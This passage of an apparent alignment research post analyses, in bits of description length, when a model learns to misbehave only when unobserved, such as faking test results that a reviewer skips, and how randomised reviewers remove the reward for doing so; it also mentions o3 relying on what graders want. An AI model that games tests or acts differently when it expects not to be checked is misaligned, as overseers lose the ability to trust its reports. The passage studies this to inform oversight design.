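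The third row shows that specifying honesty in fewer bits doesn't protect the honest policy from a rival that contains it, because the reduction applies to both policies and cancels. The reduction matters more against a rival with no honest part. In Christiano's example, a larger model that represents facts in a form close to language could remove most of the honest head's extra bits, as in the symmetry objection, and D would rise from −9,000 towards zero.

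D could also grow because developers tend to improve their observers along with their models. Suppose a reviewer skips every slow test. To identify the skipped tests, the assistant needs only the concept of a slow test, which pretraining supplies. If a better reviewer reruns all but three of 1,000 tests, and those three have nothing obvious in common, the assistant needs more information. There are about 166 million ways to choose three tests from 1,000, so specifying the right ones takes about 27 bits, which general knowledge about people would not provide. The total grows as such exceptions accumulate across projects and reviewers. If the observer is another AI model, updating it can also make what the assistant learned about it out of date.

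Better observers also reduce the reward for misbehaving, which may matter more than any increase in D. Suppose a reviewer reruns a random tenth of the tests. This reviewer is easy to describe, so the randomness hardly changes D, but even a perfect observer model can't predict which tests will be rerun. If an undetected fake gains one point and a detected one loses more than nine, faking loses points on average however large the model is, so g is negative.

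### The cost of the switch

Suppose that in a larger model, the observer model and the misbehaviour add nothing to D. The detection-sensitive policy still contains the honest one, so D can't fall below the length of the switch between honest behaviour and misbehaviour. The switch is still needed because knowing what a reviewer will miss doesn't determine what the assistant does about it. An honest assistant could use the same knowledge to point out tests that the reviewer forgot.

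The switch may be very short. As with the bad medical advice, adding one fixed vector was enough to produce a conditional behaviour in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). But it still takes some information to select this behaviour from the alternatives. For example, a network that recognises 1,000 conditions and could attach any of 1,000 kinds of misbehaviour to each has a million possible policies. If they are all equally easy to learn, choosing one takes about 20 bits. A larger network might recognise ten times as many conditions, which would add about three bits.

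At 20 bits, with the earlier figure of 0.01 bits gained per example, the policies would break even after 2,000 examples. Therefore, once the observer model requires almost no extra bits, the reward matters more than any further reduction in D.

This lower limit doesn't apply to every policy that exploits an observer. A model that has already learned a character who cheats when unwatched might need fewer bits to adopt that character, because it already includes the switch. Christiano's instrumental policy, which always gives the output it expects to score best, needs no separate switch. A model's reliance on what it believes a grader wants can grow during training without any change in size, as happened with o3. For the instrumental policy, D can fall below zero if predicting the score takes fewer bits than specifying what the developers intended.
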